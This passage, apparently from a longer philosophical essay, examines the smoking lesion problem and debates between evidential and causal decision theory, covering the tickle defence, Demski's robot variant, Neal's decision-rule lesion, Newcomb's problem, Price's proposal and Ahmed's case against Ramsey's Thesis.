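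Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this counts for much against EDT. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They agree with Eells that it is contrived to make agents uncertain of their own desires. They also argue that the problem gives the EDT agent false beliefs. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. The correlation could be real only if the others decided differently and she didn't know it. They think EDT has a serious weakness, but that other dilemmas, in which the tickle defence is no help, expose it better.

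Smoking Lesion 2 avoids the complaint about false beliefs, because carriers in that story smoke even though they follow EDT. The AI researcher Abram Demski had already avoided it differently in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). (A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument.) Demski imagines robots that store their beliefs in one module and use another to combine those beliefs with their utility function and score their options. The first module has no information about the utility function and can't observe the second. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are, just as Schwarz's agent does, so the tickle defence, which relies on agents knowing their desires, doesn't apply.

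Smoking is worth +10 to the half of the robots that enjoy it and −1 to the rest. Being destroyed is worth −100 to all of them. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes. All the robots know this, but none knows which type it is. On rare occasions, each robot picks an act at random.

Suppose that robots smoke only on those occasions. Smoking is then no evidence of a robot's type, so under EDT the smoke-lovers should smoke. But if they all did, smoking would show almost conclusively that a robot was on the hunter's list, and under EDT they should stop. They settle at a rate in between, where smoking and not smoking have the same expected utility. A calculation in the comments on the post implies that, with equal numbers of each type, this happens when smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others. A robot that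 smokes then has a 60 per cent chance of being on the list, against about 50 per cent for one that doesn't, and the extra 10 points of risk exactly offset the pleasure of smoking.

So there is a correlation in a population of only EDT agents, and because of it the smoke-lovers almost never smoke. Abstaining doesn't save any of them from the hunter. Under CDT they would smoke and be 10 better off. Demski suggests that CDT may in general be a correction for missing self-knowledge. An ideal agent could account for every influence on her decision, and the two theories would then agree. An agent who can't do this will treat her act as evidence when it isn't relevant, and CDT prevents the mistake by ignoring such evidence.

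Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, and that the fix may be to give them access to their utility functions rather than switch them to CDT. He defends the design as a plausible extrapolation from AI systems of the time and a rough model of how people can fail to know their own values.

One commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* replies that the same ignorance can make CDT do worse than EDT. In the commenter's version, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if it is going to be destroyed, but loses 90 if it isn't. A robot of the other type loses 100 by smoking in either case, and abstaining is worth 0 to both types. Every smoke-lover is on the hunter's list, and only a smoke-lover would have a reason to smoke, so a smoke-lover using EDT infers from smoking that it is on the list and values smoking at +10. A smoke-lover using CDT still gives itself only an even chance of being on the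 list, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains, missing a gain of 10. Another commenter defends CDT's choice, arguing that a robot that really had no idea of its own type would be right not to take the risk.

The first commenter blames the way the robots calculate. They use probabilities that reflect ignorance of their type, but multiply them by the utilities of only one type. If each robot averaged over both utility functions, as its ignorance seems to require, robots of both types would make the same decision and their acts would carry no information about their type. In Demski's original case, smoking would then score −45.5 and abstaining −50, so EDT would recommend smoking. But the robots would no longer act on the desires they actually have, and even those that dislike smoking would smoke.

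## Could the lesion change how Susan decides, as in Newcomb's problem?

So far the lesion has worked through Susan's desires, whether or not she can detect them. But two people with the same beliefs and desires may still choose differently if they follow different decision rules. If the lesion inclined people towards CDT, smoking would be evidence of the lesion even if Susan knew about her urges. According to Neal, Nozick discussed a lesion of this kind in his 1969 paper and seemed to find it as plausible as the others. Ahmed's premise of mental causation rules out such a lesion.

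### Why Eells and Ahmed exclude it

On pages 146–7 of his 1982 book, Eells excludes a lesion that changes how Susan decides, because a rational person follows the correct rule whether or not she has the lesion.

Neal objects that this requires everyone concerned to have got decision theory right, when at best they are trying to. Many careful people have been wrong about Newcomb's problem for decades, whichever side is right. This is a good objection because the correlation that worries Susan comes from ordinary smokers and abstainers. If the lesion affects which of them make mistakes, her own choice may be evidence that she has the lesion, unless she is certain that she isn't one of those who make mistakes.

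Ahmed's argument on page 93 doesn't assume that anyone is rational. A realistic lesion also promotes smoking among people who have never heard of it, so it must influence them through something other than their decision rule.

This shows that there is another route, but not that it is the only one. A lesion might give its carriers an urge to smoke and also incline them towards CDT. Only the urge would affect the choices of people who don't know about the correlation, but the inclination towards CDT would also affect those who do, such as Susan. Such a lesion would be odd, but Ahmed must also assume that a realistic one has no second effect.

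### Neal's story

Neal describes a case in which only people's decision rules seem to explain why some smoke and others don't. Everyone once believed that smokers got cancer more often than other people, but that smoking wasn't the cause. They all wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others refrained. Researchers later confirmed that smokers did get more cancer. They also assigned people at random to smoke or abstain, and found no difference in cancer rates, so smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires about smoking. All this is now common knowledge. The only remaining explanation seems to be that something promotes both cancer and a decision rule that favours smoking.

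Everyone in this story knows about the supposed correlation, so Ahmed's argument from uninformed smokers doesn't apply. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, that 82 per cent of carriers follow CDT and smoke, and that 82 per cent of the others follow EDT and abstain. Smoking then raises the probability of the lesion to 0.82 and abstaining lowers it to 0.18, as in the original objection, so EDT again recommends abstaining. Everyone feels the urge to smoke, so Susan learns nothing about whether she has the lesion by noticing her own urge.

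Neal's story also blocks Ahmed's argument from a weaker premise about self-knowledge. As *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reconstructs it, Susan would learn from abstaining only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which is no evidence about the lesion. In Neal's story, that inclination is excellent evidence that she doesn't have the lesion.

Neal leaves open whether an evidentialist could still argue for smoking. One could if Susan knows in advance that she follows EDT. Her probability for the lesion is then already 0.18, and if smoking wouldn't change it, smoking scores −9 and abstaining −19. But if every follower of EDT knew this and smoked, the correlation would disappear. The story therefore works only if people don't find out which rule they follow until they choose. Someone still debating the matter could easily be in that position.

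Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one. That seems too generous, because the usual lesion works like an addiction, whereas this one affects how people approach a puzzle in decision theory and does nothing else to make them smoke. The story shows that the premise of mental causation could be false, which matters if a decision theory must handle every coherent case. It does much less to weaken Ahmed's claim that EDT never gives plainly bad advice in realistic cases.

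Neal thinks that Susan should still smoke. To support this, he imagines noticing that people who decide rationally get cancer more often than people who decide irrationally. Hardly anyone would try to avoid cancer by acting in a way they considered irrational. An evidentialist could reply that this assumes abstaining is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Still, abstaining would not protect Susan from cancer, just as it would not in the ordinary case.

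### Paying for a test

Neal then supposes that, before choosing, Susan can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, though the knowledge has no value to her in itself. Under CDT she would smoke whatever the result, so she shouldn't pay. Under EDT she would abstain without the test but smoke whatever its result, because once she knows whether she has the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence of it. Neal concludes that EDT seems to recommend paying, which he finds clearly irrational.

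Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on what paying would indicate. A follower of CDT has no use for the test, so Susan's willingness to pay may be a sign that she follows EDT and probably doesn't have the lesion. But perhaps carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to take the test. With the figures already used, her plans score as follows under EDT.

| Plan | Probability of lesion | EDT score |
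|---|---|---|
| Smoke without the test | 0.82 | −41 |
| Abstain without the test | 0.18 | −19 |
| Test, then smoke, if testing is a sign of following EDT | 0.18 | −9, less the fee |
| Test, then smoke, if testing is no sign of anything | 0.50 | −25, less the fee |

If testing is a sign of following EDT, Susan should pay up to 10 for the test, the full value of the pleasure of smoking, because it lets her smoke without the bad news. If testing is no sign of anything, she should refuse even a free test, because taking it would give up the good news that comes with abstaining. She would pay in this second case too if the lesion raised her risk of cancer by only about 16 to 31 percentage points instead of 50. So Neal's conclusion doesn't hold for every set of figures, but refusing free information to keep good news is no easier to defend than paying for the test.

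Ahmed doesn't discuss this test, because he thinks such a lesion is impossible, but he answers a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* describes a version in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise you to take both boxes, so it seems you should take both without asking her. The philosopher John Pollock made the same point with a $500 test for a gene that reveals what the predictor did.

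In section 7.4.2 of his book, Ahmed replies that an agent faces different problems before and after she learns what is in the box, because her act is a sign of the contents only before she learns them. So she can rationally take one box now even though she would rationally take two once she knew. He argues that it begs the question against EDT to insist that a change in what her act indicates can't matter unless her causal beliefs also change.

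Ahmed has a point, as the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam shows. She would have no reason to study once she knew her result, but it doesn't follow that she should skip studying now. A causal decision theorist will say the cases differ because studying affects the result, whereas smoking doesn't affect the lesion. An evidentialist needn't accept that this is the difference that matters. Ahmed's reply therefore shows that EDT is consistent here, but it doesn't make the advice about the test any more attractive.

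### Why Eells takes both boxes and Ahmed takes one

Eells also applied his argument to Newcomb's problem, where something about the agent must enable the predictor to forecast her choice. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that this common cause of the prediction and the choice, like the lesion, affects a rational person's choice through her beliefs and desires. If she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice is no further evidence of the prediction. Her probability q that the million is in the box is then the same whichever option she takes. Under EDT, taking one box scores 1,000,000q and taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she should take both.

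Ahmed rejects the assumption about how the common cause works. Everyone who faces Newcomb's problem wants money and believes the same things about the boxes, yet some take one box and some take two, and the predictor can usually tell them apart. Knowing that you want money therefore doesn't reveal which group you are in. Neal notes that Ahmed thinks nobody facing the problem has evidence that they differ in any relevant way from the others facing it. Your choice therefore remains evidence of the prediction, and EDT recommends taking one box.

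Neal thinks Eells's argument fails here for a related reason. The argument works only if all the participants are perfectly rational, but then they would all make the same choice and predicting it would be trivial.

Ahmed also has independent reasons for taking one box. He endorses the argument that one-boxers end up richer on average. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) replies that for almost any two decision theories there are cases in which one does better on average, and he describes a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

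Weirich describes another of Ahmed's arguments, which uses a case called Betting on the Past. Alice is highly confident that her choices are free but determined by the past. She must take one of two bets on whether the past was such that it would cause her to take the second bet.

| | The past causes her to take bet 2 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Take bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

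Bet 1 is $9 better than bet 2 in each column, and Alice can't change the past, so CDT recommends bet 1. But she will almost certainly lose a dollar if she takes bet 1 and win a dollar if she takes bet 2. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take bet 2. Causal decision theorists reply that if she loses a dollar on bet 1, she would have lost ten on bet 2.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Ahmed's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to reconcile with what he writes about Susan. In his version, Alice and Bob can each take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 is better for Alice whatever Bob does, but EDT recommends that she leave it if they are so alike that leaving it raises her probability that he will leave his by more than 0.1 percentage points.

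That threshold is very low. Neal calculates that it is met if Alice's knowledge of people like the two of them is equivalent to having watched fewer than about 1,000 such people make this choice, with half choosing each way. Her own decision then adds enough to her evidence.

On pages 111–12, Ahmed considers whether the tickle defence applies here too. If what Alice and Bob share affects them through an inclination to take the money, and Alice already knows about hers, then her decision is no further evidence about Bob. But she may think that they share a "chancy mechanism of deliberation". Then her decision is still evidence about Bob, even if she knows her beliefs, her desires and her inclinations partway through deliberating, because she can find out what these will lead her to do only by deciding.

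Neal finds this odd, given that Ahmed dismisses a common cause that affects Susan's decision rule. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other. Ahmed's argument about Susan relies on the lesion's effect on people who know nothing about it, and nothing similar is true of Alice and Bob. People can also share a way of deliberating without sharing a preference for EDT or CDT.

But that second point creates a bigger problem for Ahmed than the one Neal raises. On page 93, Ahmed treats adherence to a decision rule as the only alternative to beliefs and desires, but the passage about Alice describes another. Suppose the lesion makes people deliberate more hastily, so that the same urge leads carriers to smoke more often than others. The lesion would then promote smoking among people who had never heard of it, which is all Ahmed's argument about uninformed smokers requires. This effect would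 also be fairly realistic, since, as Neal mentions, brain injuries and strokes can change how people think. Even if Susan knew exactly how strong her urge was, her decision might still be evidence about whether she had the lesion.

Ahmed could reply that hasty people's other choices show their haste, so Susan would already know whether she is hasty. He could also deny that someone whose deliberation depends partly on chance is following EDT. But Alice could know her own habits too, and if chance in deliberation means that Susan isn't following EDT, the same is true of Alice. Ahmed seems to need a further argument about what lesions do if he is to keep the evidence in Alice's case and exclude it in Susan's.

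### Price's alternative

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Huw Price (2011) offers evidentialists a way to recommend smoking without relying on introspection. On this approach, the correlation disappears because of Susan's position as an agent, whether or not she has noticed an urge.

Price starts from an analogy with chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should normally be 50 per cent confident of heads. David Lewis allowed an exception for a person with something like a reliable crystal ball, who should trust the ball over the known chance. The philosopher Ned Hall suggested removing the exception by treating the chances themselves as strange in such a case. Price proposes the same for causation. He argues that it should be part of what causation is that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional probabilities she uses in EDT.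 If Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, she should, while deliberating, regard cancer as equally likely whether she smokes or abstains. EDT and CDT then both recommend smoking.

The tickle defence depends on how the lesion works and on how well Susan knows herself. Price's approach depends on neither, so it would also cover cases where the smoker can't detect her urge or the lesion affects her decision rule. In Newcomb problems with a truly "supernatural" predictor, Price recommends taking one box and describes them as cases in which causation is strange. He expects critics to call this a verbal trick. Ahmed has a different reason to resist Price's approach, because he aims to show that causal beliefs are of no use in making decisions, whereas Price uses them to determine the probabilities that EDT requires.

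### Ahmed's case against Ramsey's Thesis

Ramsey's Thesis, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is a simpler and broader claim about agency. According to the thesis, a rational agent who is deliberating must not treat the acts she is considering as evidence of anything in her past. The lesion is in Susan's past, so the thesis would remove the objection to EDT however the lesion worked. But the prediction in Newcomb's problem is also in the past, so the thesis would make EDT recommend taking both boxes. Ahmed therefore can't use the thesis to defend smoking while recommending one box, and in chapter 8 he argues that it is false.

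In *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*, Schwarz sets out the best argument Ahmed considers for the thesis. On this argument, when you deliberate, asking what you will do is the same as asking what you should do. A gambling addict may know that she has often given in to temptation. Her past is evidence that she will gamble again but gives her no reason to gamble, so she should set it aside while she decides. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that facts about her past still bear on the prediction even if they needn't bear on what she intends.

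Schwarz isn't sure about this distinction but thinks the argument fails anyway. At the start of deliberation, you can expect to do one thing while wondering whether you should do another. Even at the end, what you expect to do can differ from what you think you should do, if you doubt your own rationality. A hypothesis about the past can also be evidence of what you will do without being a reason to do it.

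Ahmed also argues that the thesis leads agents to lose money. In his case Psycho-Insurance, you first choose whether to press a button. If a reliable predictor expected you to press it, pressing costs you $1, and otherwise pressing wins you $1. Then, before you learn the prediction, you can bet that it was correct, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

| Plan | Predictor expected you to press | Predictor expected you not to press |
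|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you begin 70 per cent confident that the predictor expected you to press. You can foresee that you will take the bet, because once you have made your choice about the button, you can treat it as evidence of the prediction. But under Ramsey's Thesis you can't treat it that way while you are still choosing. Not pressing therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × (−1.50) + 0.3 × 0.50 = −$0.90, compared with −$0.50 for pressing. So you press, take the bet and lose 50 cents for certain, when you could have avoided any loss by doing nothing. If you could treat your choice as evidence while making it, and the predictor were right nine times out of ten, not pressing and then betting would be worth 30 cents on average.

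Ahmed also uses the case against CDT. Weirich answers that a causal decision theorist can judge each choice separately and deny that the sequence must be the best one available. A defender of the thesis could give the same reply. Schwarz thinks CDT can avoid the loss altogether. As you become convinced that you shouldn't press, you should also become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and not pressing then looks better. This argument may save CDT, but it doesn't help Ramsey's Thesis, because it treats what you expect to do as evidence of an earlier prediction. Schwarz, who defends CDT here, agrees with Ahmed that the thesis is "implausible and unmotivated".
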